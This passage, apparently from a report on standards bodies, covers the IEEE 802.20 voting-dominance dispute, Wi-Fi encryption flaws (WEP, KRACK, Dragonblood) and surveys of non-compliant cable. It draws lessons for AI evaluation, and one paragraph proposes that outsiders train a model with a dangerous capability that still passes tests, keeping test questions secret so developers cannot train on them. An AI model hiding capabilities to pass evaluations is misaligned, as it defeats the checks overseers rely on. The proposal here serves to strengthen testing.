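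The 802.11n and ultrawideband groups both belonged to the IEEE and needed a 75 per cent vote, so the voting threshold cannot explain why only 802.11n finished. The competing ultrawideband designs differed much more than the 802.11n designs did. Intel and Texas Instruments, opponents in 802.11n, both supported an ultrawideband design that divided the spectrum into several bands. Freescale, formerly Motorola's chip business, wanted to send very short pulses across a much wider range at once. A product that supported both designs would have needed something close to two radios, so the camps could not combine parts of each as the Wi-Fi chipmakers had done.

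Each camp also had its own industry group and could try to sell products without the IEEE's approval, so it lost less by waiting. With *W* − *L* large and *c* small, the formula implies a very long delay. The members instead stopped and left the two designs to compete in the market.

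## IEEE 802.20: one company's dominance and the change of voting rules

Neither side had enough votes to win in the 802.11n and ultrawideband groups, but in another IEEE group, 802.20, opponents accused the chipmaker Qualcomm of having enough votes to get its way. The group was writing a mobile broadband standard that would give people in cars and trains moving at up to 250 km/h a connection of at least 1 megabit a second. The IEEE approved the project in December 2002, and on 8 June 2006 its Standards Board suspended all work on it.

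The group was in dispute from the start. In March 2003 its members elected officers, but the executive committee of IEEE 802, which oversees the IEEE's networking groups, refused to confirm them. An appeals panel of the IEEE Computer Society found that the election had been proper. The committee had given no reason for its refusal, which made the decision look arbitrary, and the panel told it to reconsider.

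### How a company gains votes

IEEE working groups usually give votes to individuals, who earn them by attending meetings. In the Wi-Fi group, which has the same parent committee as 802.20, a person could vote after attending two of the last four plenary meetings, or one plenary and one of the interim meetings held in between (Miller, 2007). A company can therefore gain votes by sending more engineers. It can also pay outside consultants to attend, and if they register under the names of their own firms, the other members cannot tell how many votes the company has.

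Technical decisions in 802.20 needed 75 per cent approval. Arnie Greenspan, who became chair after the suspension, used "positive dominance" to mean packing a meeting to get a proposal through, and "negative dominance" to mean controlling just over a quarter of the votes to stop one.

Both sides sent more people between 2004 and 2006. The IEEE 802.20 Working Group's *IEEE 802.20WG Voters List* (2004) has 11 Qualcomm employees and one from Intel. Ho Sang's *Draft Meeting Minutes, 802.20 Plenary Meeting* (2006) includes declarations of affiliation from 23 Qualcomm employees and 13 from Intel. The two lists are not strictly comparable, since the second includes some people who had not yet earned a vote.

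### The complaints against Qualcomm and the chair

The dispute that led to the suspension began in September 2005, when Jerry Upton, the chair, presented a revised procedure for choosing a technology, edited it during the meeting, and had it approved by 25 votes to 1. Jette, Oprescu-Surcobe and colleagues (2006) set out the objections of Motorola, a rival of Qualcomm, in *Critical Failures the IEEE 802.20 Technology Selection Process Document*. Companies had 32 days to submit a complete design, whereas the 802.11n group, whose procedure Upton had adapted, had allowed almost 90. The documents for one of Qualcomm's two designs ran to 915 pages. Motorola's engineers considered making a proposal but decided not to. Only Qualcomm and the Japanese company Kyocera submitted complete designs, and by January 2006 they had combined them.

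Two Motorola engineers and a consultant, James Mollenauer, appealed. In spring 2006 a three-person panel ruled that members had not been given the required four hours of meeting time to study the procedure, and that Upton had apparently not fully told them what he had changed. It called his conduct "not consistent with open and transparent development of standards". But it thought Motorola's request for six months of submissions was excessive. It let voting on the draft continue and gave the appellants a chance to submit a design in July, if the members voted to accept the procedure retroactively.

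According to the timeline in Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale*, an Intel engineer alleged in January 2006 that 20 or more consultants appeared to be voting improperly as a block. RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm, Intel trade barbs over 802.20 suspension* dates Intel's complaint to 8 February and also reports a charge that Upton had violated IEEE procedures.

Upton was a consultant for Qualcomm. The timeline dates his disclosure to June 2006, but the voters list of November 2004 already gave his affiliation as "JUpton Consulting; Qualcomm". Seven other consultants were listed only under their own firms in 2004 but declared Qualcomm as their affiliation in 2006. With Upton and two newcomers, that makes ten outside consultants, half the number Intel alleged. The lists neither confirm nor refute Intel's figure, because some of the seven may have started working for Qualcomm after 2004, and several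 more consultants declared no affiliation beyond their own firms. Motorola also had a consultant, Mollenauer, who was listed only under his own firm in 2004 and declared Motorola in 2006.

Estimates of Qualcomm's total voting strength vary. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* put it at two-thirds to three-quarters of the votes, without giving a source. A year later Greenspan counted 32 per cent for one company, which he did not name. The two figures may be closer than they look, because a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, was half the members. If everyone from a company with 32 per cent of the membership came to a meeting that barely had a quorum, they would make up 64 per cent of those present.

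### Qualcomm's counter-charge

Qualcomm's Ronny Haraldsvik told RCR Wireless that Intel's appeals were stalling or even hijacking tactics by a company that wanted to push its own version of mobile broadband. Intel and Motorola were backing WiMAX, the trade name for equipment built to the standards of another IEEE group, 802.16. That group had finished a mobile version of its standard in 2005, and 802.20 would compete with it directly.

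Attendance supports Qualcomm's account. Urgent Communications reported that for most of 2005 the companies in the WiMAX group each sent at most one representative to 802.20, and that their people then began arriving "in droves". An Intel employee had also moved to postpone the choice of technology until March 2006 to allow more proposals. Intel had WiMAX to sell, so it did not need 802.20 to succeed. Farrell and Simcoe's model does not include a participant in this position.

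Intel and Motorola had commercial motives for complaining, but their complaints could still be valid, and the appeal panel had upheld much of Motorola's. Qualcomm could have been packing the group with its supporters while its rivals were stalling the group's work.

### What the Standards Board found

On 5 May 2006, Steve Mills, chair of the Standards Board, wrote to warn the participants of the IEEE's concern that disclosures of affiliation had been "materially incomplete" and that the group "has become dominated" (Mills, 2006). By then the members had voted on the draft twice, and a majority had supported it both times.

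The suspension followed five weeks later. Mills (2006), in *Status of 802.20*, gave two main reasons. The group had faced appeals since its beginning and had become far more contentious than was normal at the IEEE. A preliminary investigation had also revealed "a lack of transparency, possible 'dominance,' and other irregularities". The word "possible" made this more cautious than the May letter. Mills named no company in either document. The board cancelled two meetings and froze voting rights, so nobody could gain or lose them during the suspension.

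The board then called for evidence. It refused anonymous submissions and required submitters to say who was paying for the submission or for their participation in IEEE 802 (IEEE Standards Association's *Invitation for submissions for consideration in the investigation of the IEEE 802.20* (2006)).

### New officers, disclosure and oversight

The board announced its remedies in September 2006. Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward* reports that the board replaced all the officers and dissolved the groups that voted on drafts and dealt with comments. The members could keep their existing draft or consider other technology.

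Neutral people were hard to find, even among the supervisors. The IEEE 802 Executive Committee's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* records that seven of its 18 members had a conflict or chose to stand aside. Greenspan, who became chair in November, compared the job to Daniel's in the lions' den. The two vice-chairs confirmed in July 2007, Mollenauer and Mark Klerer, came from opposite sides. Klerer had declared a Qualcomm subsidiary as his employer eight months earlier. The members approved them 44 to 0, so they seem to have accepted a balance of interests instead of strict neutrality.

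The second remedy was disclosure, and Matthew Sherman, the executive committee's first vice-chair, explained the details to members. At every meeting, participants had to name anyone who had directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored their attendance, along with the parent company that ultimately controlled each sponsor. The IEEE would publish the answers. Nobody could earn or keep a vote without disclosing. Anyone who answered falsely could lose their membership, and others with the same affiliation could be penalized. Consultants bound by confidentiality agreements had to get a waiver or give up their vote.

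Third, the Standards Board and the executive committee each set up an oversight committee for the group. Intel welcomed the changes as a way to restore "fairness and openness", according to RCR Wireless' *20 working group officers dismissed after in-fighting about standard*. Qualcomm declined to comment. Appeals against the removal of the officers and the cancelled ballot were still pending when the group met again in November.

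### One vote per organisation

Disclosure showed who was voting together but did not reduce their votes. According to Gillies's *IEEE 802.20 Meeting Notes* (2007), Greenspan told members on 16 July 2007 that one company still had 32 per cent of the voting membership. Another group had 28 per cent, enough to block progress at some meetings. Some members had never voted against anything of consequence, and others had never voted in favour.

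That evening the executive committee's unconflicted members voted 7 to 0 to give each organisation one vote, effective immediately. The quorum of 52 implies that the group had about 103 individual voters. Greenspan's later list, *Voting Members of 802.20*, has 16 organisations. A company that had held a third of the individual votes now had one vote in 16, about 6 per cent, and if all 16 voted, five would have to vote against a proposal to block it.

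The members sent the draft to a ballot that week with no votes against, according to Microwave Journal. The new rule cannot fully explain that result. A few hours before the executive committee acted, Greenspan had asked who would approve the standard if the group resolved their comments. Nearly everyone said they would, and nobody said no.

The IEEE also counted by organisation in the wider ballot of 2008, where the oversight committee grouped 153 people into 70 blocs. In the first repeat ballot, 44 blocs approved and 14 objected. *Recirculation Results* (IEEE 802.20 Oversight Committee, 2008) puts approval at 75.9 per cent by bloc and 77.3 per cent by individual. For the next round, IEEE 802.20 reported 76.3 per cent by bloc and about 75.5 per cent by individual. The draft reached 75 per cent by either count in both rounds. The rule may still have been necessary, because companies had little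 reason to recruit extra voters once the IEEE was going to count them together.

Roger Marks, who chaired the WiMAX group, argued that a valid objection had been left out of the count in the first repeat ballot. Including it would have raised the number of objecting blocs from 14 to 15 and lowered approval to 74.6 per cent, just below the threshold. The oversight committee counted the disputed bloc as an abstention, partly because the voter had marked an earlier comment as one that did not need to be satisfied.

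### Approval in 2008 and the market

The Standards Board approved 802.20 on 12 June 2008 by 14 votes to none, with two abstentions. That was 66 months after the project began and two years after the suspension began. The suspension lasted about five months, and the group spent the rest of the two years reviewing its old decisions, revising the draft and holding new ballots. It would have had to do some of this work anyway. Qualcomm had hoped to finish by the end of 2006, but 802.11n's record is a reason to treat such forecasts with caution.

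By 2008 there was little demand for 802.20. The American operator Sprint Nextel had chosen WiMAX in August 2006, while the 802.20 group was suspended, and expected to spend about $2.5 billion on it over the next two years. The suspension was probably not the deciding factor, because WiMAX already had a finished mobile standard and 802.20 would not have had one by then even on Qualcomm's schedule. In 2007 a writer for Electronic Design guessed that the group's work was "too little too late", since WiMAX and third-generation mobile networks were both well under way.

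Kyocera's part of the standard was already in use when the IEEE approved it. Operators in more than ten countries were running the company's iBurst system, according to 3G4G (2008), but the standard did not create a larger market. Nikolich listed the group as hibernating in 2013. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Local and Metropolitan Area Networks* (2008) was withdrawn in May 2018, and the group has disbanded.

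The remedies gave the members a process they could finish and the IEEE could defend. But the remedies also further delayed a standard that was already late, and they could not make operators want it.

### Knowing who pays whom

The board could freeze voting rights, remove the officers and dissolve the ballot groups without knowing who was paying the members. But it had to know candidates' ties to choose neutral replacements, and one vote per organisation could not work at all without knowing the members' ties.

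Entity voting increases the incentive to hide a payment. Under individual voting, a company that secretly hired one more consultant gained about 1 per cent of the votes in 802.20. Under entity voting, a consultant who passed as an independent firm would have become the seventeenth organisation, with about 6 per cent of the votes. Several one-person consultancies counted as separate blocs in the 2008 ballot. The oversight committee therefore reserved the right to use "other information available" besides members' own declarations, which somebody had to collect and judge.

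After the approval, Greenspan recommended a return to normal voting. Takefman (2008), in *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights*, agreed, calling the special arrangements a drain on the IEEE's resources but admitting that the dominance problem might remain. An Intel employee asked what had changed to justify ending the arrangements. In the same debate, James Gilb, who proposed the return, pointed out that the group's rules did not define an entity.

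Entity voting also does not stop separate companies from acting together. In 2016 the executive committee told the Standards Board that it had found "evidence of dominance" in the Wi-Fi group, in IEEE 802's *Evidence of dominance notification from the 802 LMSC Sponsor to Standards Association*. The investigation concerned special interest groups, in which participants from different companies co-ordinated their proposals. Critics of the finding replied that nobody had directed the votes and that some of the groups' proposals had failed (IEEE 802). Under entity voting, such an alliance would still have had one vote for each member company.

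A committee on AI evaluation would need a broader disclosure rule than 802.20's, which covered only support for a person's participation in the group. An academic whose laboratory relies on a developer's grants or free computing time could truthfully declare no sponsor under that rule. So could a testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer but pays for its own attendance at meetings. Experts' affiliations are already disputed in the European work on AI standards.

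## Wi-Fi security: certified products with a broken protocol

Wi-Fi's original encryption failed because the standard itself was flawed, whereas the 802.20 dispute was about who controlled the text. Members had agreed on the Wi-Fi standard, and manufacturers followed it and made products that worked together. The first Wi-Fi standard, 802.11 (1997), included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which encrypted the radio traffic between a laptop and an access point, the base station that connects it to the network. The Wi-Fi Alliance, then under another name, began certifying products in 2000. By the end of 2001, researchers had shown that someone within radio range could read and forge WEP traffic.

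### How WEP repeated its keys

WEP encrypts messages with a stream cipher called RC4. A stream cipher stretches a short key into a long run of random-looking bits, called the keystream. It combines the keystream with the message using exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies XOR again. Anything XORed with itself gives zero, so the keystream cancels, leaving the original message.

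The keystream also cancels if a sender uses it twice. Suppose two messages, *P*₁ and *P*₂, go out under the same keystream *K*. An eavesdropper who records both can compute

(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂.

Anyone who knows one message can now work out the other. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001), point out that an attacker can arrange to know one, for example by sending the victim an email and waiting for them to download it over Wi-Fi.

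WEP's designers seem to have known about this danger. They gave each packet its own keystream, made from the network's secret key and a 24-bit number called the initialization vector (IV), which travels unencrypted with the packet. But most networks had one secret key for everybody and rarely changed it, so the keystream repeated whenever the IV did. There are *N* = 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible IVs. If devices choose them at random, the chance that *n* packets all have different ones is roughly

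e^(−*n*²/2*N*),

which falls to one half at *n* = √(2*N* ln 2), or about 4,800 packets. An access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits a second gets there in about 12 seconds.

If a card counts its IVs upwards from zero, the first repeat doesn't come until about 11 hours at that speed. But the cards that Borisov and colleagues examined restarted at zero every time someone plugged them into a laptop, so they reused the low IVs often. American export rules had limited WEP's secret key to 40 bits. Some manufacturers sold a "128-bit" version, but the longer key did not help because the IV was still 24 bits.

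WEP also failed to protect against tampering. Each packet carried a checksum designed to catch random transmission errors. An attacker could flip chosen bits of an encrypted packet and calculate which checksum bits to flip to match. By changing the destination address this way, the attacker could make the access point decrypt a packet and forward it to the attacker's computer.

In August 2001, *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) described a worse attack, which recovers the secret key itself. The first byte of RC4's output leaks information about the key, and the paper called the cipher "completely insecure" as WEP used it. An eavesdropper needed several million packets to recover the key. Within a week, another team had carried out the attack on a real network with ordinary equipment.

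### What the interoperability tests missed

An interoperability test connects one maker's laptop card to another maker's access point and checks that data gets through. With WEP it did, because two products with the same secret key could read each other's packets. The test does not check whether an eavesdropper could read them too.

The need to interoperate also stopped careful manufacturers from fixing the problem alone. The standard recommended a new IV for each packet but did not require one, so a product could use the same IV for every packet and still comply. A receiver that rejected repeated IVs would have blocked many forgeries, but also packets from compliant products. Borisov and colleagues call this a flaw in the standard and blame an old rule of network engineering, that a device should be strict in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. The rule helps products connect,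 but it also lets an attacker use any weak option the standard allows.

Some manufacturers added their own encryption once WEP's weaknesses were known. David Cohen, who chaired the certifying association, told IT World Canada that these schemes did not work with one another. Until there was a common fix, buyers had to choose between better security and the ability to mix equipment from different manufacturers.

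### From the published flaw to the repair

The committee's chair, Stuart Kerry, answered the Berkeley researchers in a February 2001 letter, reproduced in Slashdot's *Chair of IEEE 802.11 Responds to WEP Security Flaws*. Kerry wrote that WEP was only meant to match the privacy of a wired network inside a locked building, that the attacks took considerable time and money, and that WEP still deterred the vast majority of attackers. Two officers of the certifying association helped draft the letter. Kerry was right that many users had not switched WEP on, which was a bigger risk. But his claim about the time and money required held only until the August attack, six months later.

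Kerry also said that work on stronger security had begun in July 1999. The first detailed warnings were in the committee's own IEEE 802.11 documents. According to the timeline in the lecture slides *WEP security*, Simon, Aboba and Moore described some weaknesses in March 2000, and Walker followed in October with the paper *Unsafe at any key size*. The Berkeley attacks became public on 30 January 2001.

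Some members still wanted a milder warning against WEP. An early draft of the repair, 802.11i, said nobody should use WEP when there was any alternative. In comments Buchman (2001) collected that May, one reviewer objected that this "overstates the point somewhat" and proposed calling WEP "not recommended" if the new security services were present.

802.11i contained two replacements. The first, TKIP, had to run on equipment already sold, so its designers kept RC4 and added protections. They lengthened the packet counter to 48 bits, which would take about 21,000 years to run out at the speed above. They also mixed the counter into the key more thoroughly and added a check designed to detect forgery. Because old processors could run only a weak check, a device that detected a forgery had to change its keys. The second replacement, CCMP, needed newer hardware and used the Advanced Encryption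 Standard (AES), a cipher NIST had just approved.

In April 2003, before the IEEE had finished 802.11i, the Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying products to a subset of the draft built around TKIP, which it named Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). Four years later, it also certified 802.11n products to a draft for the sake of speed. The IEEE approved 802.11i in June 2004. The Alliance called its certification for the full standard WPA2 and made it mandatory for new products in March 2006.

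| Flaw published | Months to WPA certification | Months to 802.11i approval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 (Simon, Aboba and Moore) | 37 | 51 |
| October 2000 (Walker) | 30 | 44 |
| January 2001 (Borisov and colleagues) | 27 | 41 |
| August 2001 (Fluhrer and colleagues) | 20 | 34 |

Certifying part of the draft therefore saved 14 months. Buyers still went more than two years without a common fix for a scheme, even though the method for breaking it was public. Some of the delay was due to the old equipment, because without it the committee could have skipped TKIP.

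### KRACK

WPA2 lasted 13 years before anyone published a serious attack on its central protocol. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium published one in October 2017, and it involved a repeated keystream, the same mistake as in WEP.

A laptop joining a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. When the third message arrives, the laptop installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero, and then sends the fourth message. The key and the counter together determine the keystream, so the counter must never go back while the key stays the same. But if the access point does not receive the fourth message, it resends the third, and the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets the counter. An attacker can force this by blocking the fourth message. Vanhoef and Piessens called the method a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

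Because the error was in the standard, products that implemented it correctly were vulnerable. Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows avoided the main attack by rejecting the repeated third message, which the standard required them to accept. A strict conformity test would have counted this against them. Android 6 fared worst because its software followed a remark in the standard about clearing the key from memory after installation, so the second time it installed the key, it used all zeros.

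Academics had proved the handshake secure in 2005. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the proof was probably correct. It showed that the key stayed secret, and KRACK does not reveal the key. Other proofs showed that the encryption was safe as long as the counter never repeated. Apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption together.

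The repair was much quicker than WEP's because manufacturers could deliver it as a software update. Vanhoef started telling manufacturers in July 2017, and several had patches ready when the flaw was made public on 16 October. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2017) assured users that their devices, "whether patched or unpatched", would "continue working well together". This compatibility was useful to customers, but it also meant an ordinary interoperability test could not have distinguished a safe device from a vulnerable one. The Alliance added a test for KRACK to its certification.

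Eight days later, Vanhoef asked for more testing at an Alliance meeting in Bucharest. The slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), propose that certifiers send products malformed messages and check that a device using encryption rejects unencrypted data. Testing how products handle messages they should never receive would catch known kinds of mistake, but probably not a new kind, as KRACK was. Vanhoef also warned that many devices would never get an update.

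The first official fix to the standard was incomplete. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Release the Kraken* how to bypass it and found flaws in some manufacturers' patches. Other researchers have since built a mathematical model of WPA2 that reproduces KRACK, and proved that certain countermeasures prevent the attack.

### WPA3

The Alliance launched WPA3 in 2018. Its main improvement for home users was a new handshake, Dragonfly, meant to stop an attacker who had recorded a login from guessing the password offline. In April 2019 researchers disclosed a group of flaws in Dragonfly, which they called Dragonblood (Slashdot, *Dragonblood Vulnerabilities Disclosed in Wi-Fi WPA3 Standard*). On some devices, processing time varied slightly with the password, so an attacker who measured it could rule out wrong guesses. In 2021 Vanhoef published another set of flaws, FragAttacks. A few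 of them had been part of Wi-Fi's design since 1997, and WPA3 did not prevent them.

Dragonfly gives the best evidence on whether openness matters, because the same design went through two standards bodies. Vanhoef writes in a blog post that it entered the 802.11 standard in 2011 with little involvement from security researchers. Significant criticism came only when its supporters proposed it for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The IETF develops TLS on public mailing lists, but TLS is also more important than any one Wi-Fi handshake, so it would attract more critics even if both bodies were equally open.

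### Closed meetings, paywalls and missing cryptographers

Kerry insisted in 2001 that WEP had come from a "completely open process", since anybody could take part. Green describes the IEEE's method as closed-door meetings. They are talking about different kinds of openness. Anyone could join the Wi-Fi group, but its attendance rule for voters suits an employee of a chipmaker better than an academic who wants to check one chapter. Outsiders can also buy a draft and comment on it during a 60-day public review, and the group must reply. Vanhoef thinks few researchers do this, because they must pay before they can tell whether the draft is worth studying.

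Price also deterred people from reading the finished standards. Borisov and colleagues complained that the standard cost hundreds of dollars. The IEEE now gives away published 802.11 standards after six months, but Green and Vanhoef both object that manufacturers are already building products by then. Robert Graham, a security analyst quoted in a *WIRED* article carried by MacSurfer, said the flaw behind KRACK lasted so long because researchers couldn't get the standards. That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 proof, which was written by researchers who clearly had the text. Free access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw. Schneier (2017), in *New KRACK Attack Against Wi-Fi Encryption*, called the attack "blindingly obvious once it's pointed out", and Green told *WIRED* that people were still finding bugs in TLS after 20 years of public scrutiny.

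A shortage of cryptographers explains WEP better than it explains WPA2. Cryptographers already knew the dangers of repeating a keystream and of using an error-detecting checksum to guard against deliberate tampering. The Berkeley researchers Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner say in *Security of the WEP algorithm* that public review by protocol experts would "surely" have avoided the problems. The committee listened to them afterwards. In an email thread headed by Carlo (2001), *802.11 Fires Back After Press Security Hoopla*, Kerry told colleagues that the researchers had attended a meeting of the security subgroup and made valuable suggestions. He also reported that they had called the February letter accurate, which seems inconsistent with their paper.

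By 2017 the group had plenty of experts to call on. *Security vulnerability in 802.11* (Stanley, 2017) reproduces a message in which the group's chair named ten advisers on KRACK. They included Russ Housley, a former chair of the IETF; Jouni Malinen, who wrote much of the Wi-Fi software that Linux uses; and Dan Harkins, the designer of Dragonfly. The list does not show who reviewed 802.11i before 2004, but given the use of AES and the later proofs, the drafters were probably not amateurs. Nobody had the specific job of attacking the complete protocol before the IEEE approved it.

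### The AES competition

NIST made such attacks part of the procedure when it chose AES. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher, and in August 1998 it published 15 candidates and asked the public to break them. Cryptographers found an attack on one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, during the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999, chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in October 2000 and published the standard in November 2001.

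The public attacks did not make AES unusually slow to standardize. It took 58 months from NIST's announcement to the standard, the same as Category 6 cable and one month less than the Wi-Fi group took from starting work on stronger security to approving 802.11i.

The competition also made better use of rivalry. A cipher designer who wanted to eliminate a rival had to publish an attack that other people could check, whereas a company in the 802.11n group could hurt a competing design by voting against it, whatever its merits. NIST made the final choice, so no camp could block it. Submitters had to give up royalties if they won, which reduced the private gain from winning. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a smaller private gain gives each side less reason to hold out.

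KRACK exploited a flaw in the Wi-Fi protocol to reset the counter that the protocol fed into AES. AES itself, the component that had been tested by public attack, was not broken. A competition on the whole protocol would have been harder to run, because a cipher has a narrow, fixed job, while a Wi-Fi handshake has to handle lost messages, old equipment and several kinds of network.

Competitions also miss security flaws. NIST's evaluators thought that the table look-ups in Rijndael, the cipher that became AES, were safe from timing attacks, but by 2005 researchers had extracted AES keys by timing ordinary software. In NIST's later competition for encryption that could resist quantum computers, a candidate called SIKE withstood almost five years of public study. In 2022 two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet approved SIKE, so the competition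 worked, but the years without a successful attack had been weaker evidence of security than they seemed.

A committee on AI evaluation could use this method by publishing several candidate measurement procedures and inviting outsiders to train a model that has a dangerous capability but still passes. It would have to keep the test questions secret, since developers might train on them, much as cryptographers publish a cipher and keep only the key secret.

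## Certified cables: what tests of products on the market found

The Category 6 standard for network cable was sound, unlike the flawed standard that made Wi-Fi products vulnerable, but many products sold as Category 6 did not meet it. Quabbin Wire & Cable, an American cable maker, bought 149 patch cords from 34 vendors within a year of the standard's approval and published the test results in *Testing Proves Most Cords Fail TIA Requirements* (2003). Some 83 per cent of the Category 6 cords failed, as did 70 per cent of the cords sold as Category 5e, an older and less demanding grade.

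Most of those buyers had only the maker's claims, printed on the cord or the packet. Later tests found equally bad failures in cable that carried the marks of independent laboratories.

### What a mark on a cable can mean

Cable installed in American buildings has to meet two sets of requirements. The TIA's categories cover electrical performance, and the National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt as law, covers fire. Cable for a plenum (a space above a ceiling or under a floor where a building's air circulates) must spread little flame and give off little smoke. Cable for a riser (a shaft between floors) must not carry flame from one floor to the next.

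The cheapest way to claim compliance is a supplier's declaration, in which the maker states in writing that the product meets the standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, say this generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where penalties and recalls can deal with noncompliant products.

A maker can also pay an outside laboratory to test a few samples once. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), a draft guide to certification schemes, states that the certificate covers the type of product tested and that items made afterwards "cannot be described as 'certified'".

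A certifier has to keep checking to cover later production. It can take samples at the factory, where it may be able to stop a bad batch before anyone buys it, or buy them on the market, which shows what customers receive. Buying on the market costs more, and the product is already in use by the time the certifier finds a fault. The electrical code requires certification with periodic inspection of production. But UL Solutions' *Plenum and Riser Communications Cables* points out that no federal regulation requires outside certification, so importers can bring in uncertified cable for uses the code does not cover, such as patch cords, and some of it ends up inside buildings.

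After installation, a contractor can connect a tester to both ends of a cable and measure its electrical performance. This test also catches poor workmanship, but it cannot show how the cable would burn.

### Cables bought from distributors

Established cable makers, distributors and materials suppliers formed the Communications Cable and Connectivity Association (CCCA) in 2007. Members suspected that new, cheap brands would not pass the fire tests, so the association paid an independent laboratory to test nine imported cables bought from North American distributors. CCCA's *Independent Testing Uncovers Serious Fire Safety Concerns with Many Communications Cables* (2008) reports that eight failed on fire safety and none met every requirement.

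Three more rounds followed, described in CCCA (2009), CCCA (2010) and CCCA (2012).

| Year | Products tested | Requirement | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9 imported cables | Fire safety | 8 |
| 2009 | 8 imported cables | Fire safety | 6 |
| 2010 | 379 Category 6 patch cords from little-known makers | Electrical | 322 |
| 2010 | 120 Category 6 patch cords from well-known makers | Electrical | 0 |
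| 2012 | 6 imported cables | Fire safety | 5 |

Many of the failures were large. In 2012 one cable burned so fiercely that the laboratory had to shut down the test chamber within three minutes. Of the patch cords that failed in 2010, 45 per cent missed the limit by at least 6 decibels, or about four times the permitted noise power.

All nine cables in the 2008 test carried marks from independent laboratories, according to an interview with the association's director, Frank Peri, in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *CCCA cautions* (2009). Some marks may have been counterfeit, but Peri thought a mark "may have been totally legitimate at one time", because a maker could pass the original test and later make worse cable. Factories moved or changed the machines that coat the wire, and certifiers sampled too rarely to catch the changes. Certifiers also usually took their follow-up samples from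 the factory, where a maker expecting an inspector could have good cable ready.

### Who chose the samples

CCCA's members included the cable makers Belden and CommScope, the distributor Anixter, and chemical companies such as DuPont. These companies lose sales to cheap imports. An outside laboratory did the fire tests, so the measurements are probably sound, but CCCA chose which cables to send.

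In 2008 the association picked its nine samples at random, but only from imported brands of the kind its members already distrusted, so the result can't be generalised to all cable. Even for those brands, eight failures in nine random samples are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 52 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. In 2009 the association deliberately took five of its eight samples from companies that had failed the year before. Six of the eight samples failed, but because of how they were chosen, that figure can't be used to estimate how common bad cable was. The fact that four of the five companies failed again is still informative.

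None of the fire tests included well-known brands for comparison. The 2010 patch-cord test did, and the gap it found, 85 per cent against zero, is much too wide to be chance. But the 499 cords came from only 16 brands, and cords of one brand tend to pass or fail together because they share materials and assembly methods, so the effective sample was smaller than 499. The association did not name the brands or explain how it chose them.

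Quabbin's test supports the association's result, although Quabbin also had an interest, because it had trained assemblers to make compliant cords. Most of the cords it tested failed, but it excluded those that large manufacturers sell as part of a complete system. Quabbin attributed many of the failures to damaged cable and inconsistent assembly. A cord costing about $1 and another costing almost $20 both failed, so price was not a reliable guide. The association said that the problem was not necessarily regional, and many of its own members had factories overseas.

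Established companies have had failures too. According to the CPSC, the American consumer safety regulator, the manufacturer HCM recalled plenum cable in 2005, including some it had made for Superior Essex to sell as its own. Superior Essex later joined CCCA.

The one benefit of the association's commercial interest was that somebody paid for the tests. But outsiders could not repeat them, unlike the attacks in the AES competition, because they did not know which cables the association had bought.

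### UL's survey

UL Solutions, the testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, bought plenum and riser cable on the open market in 2020. It reported the share of each type that had a "significant" fault.

| Mark on the cable | Plenum cable | Riser cable |
|---|---|---|
| UL's | 0% | 14% |
| Another recognised laboratory's | 70% | 53% |
| None, only the maker's declaration | 100% | 75% |

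UL competes with the other laboratories for customers, and its white paper gives no sample sizes, so the 14 per cent could be one failure in seven. UL also set its own threshold for a significant fault. Plenum cable fails the official test if flame travels more than five feet, but UL counted only cable on which flame travelled more than six, and it allowed a similar margin for smoke. The zero therefore means that no UL-certified plenum cable failed badly, though some may have failed narrowly. UL does report its own riser failures in the white paper, and says it withdrew permission to use those cables in risers. In an infographic, UL Solutions (2022) gives the other laboratories' failure rates but leaves out the 14 per cent.

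NIST notes in a presentation on software security that outside certifiers have no stake in the sale of a product but "do have a financial interest in the conformity assessment". UL has reason to make its mark look better than its competitors' marks, and also to keep its customers, who pay for certification and want to pass.

Even so, the ranking is plausible. None of the cables that failed CCCA's fire tests in 2012 had UL certification. Peri suggested that dishonest makers might be moving to laboratories with more lenient programmes, or printing those laboratories' marks without permission. The laboratories would be at fault only in the first case, and UL's survey does not distinguish between the two cases.

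### Why non-compliant cable kept selling

UL's chemical analysis of plenum cable with significant faults found no flame retardants or smoke suppressants in the jacket. Leaving them out saved the maker money, and ordinary buyers could not tell because good and bad cable look alike. Once a contractor installs the cable above a ceiling, it is out of sight, and its behaviour in a fire stays unknown until a fire occurs.

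Patch cords were also hard to check at first. The TIA published its first test procedure for them in 2002, as part of the Category 6 standard. The procedure required a network analyser (a laboratory instrument), complicated fixtures and trained staff. Quabbin says most of the companies assembling cords could not afford this, knew their customers could not either, and could therefore "claim anything".

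Distributors were better placed to find out. Peri told Cabling Installation & Maintenance that some knew they were selling bad cable, some truly did not know, and "some don't want to know".

### Cheaper tests and traceable labels

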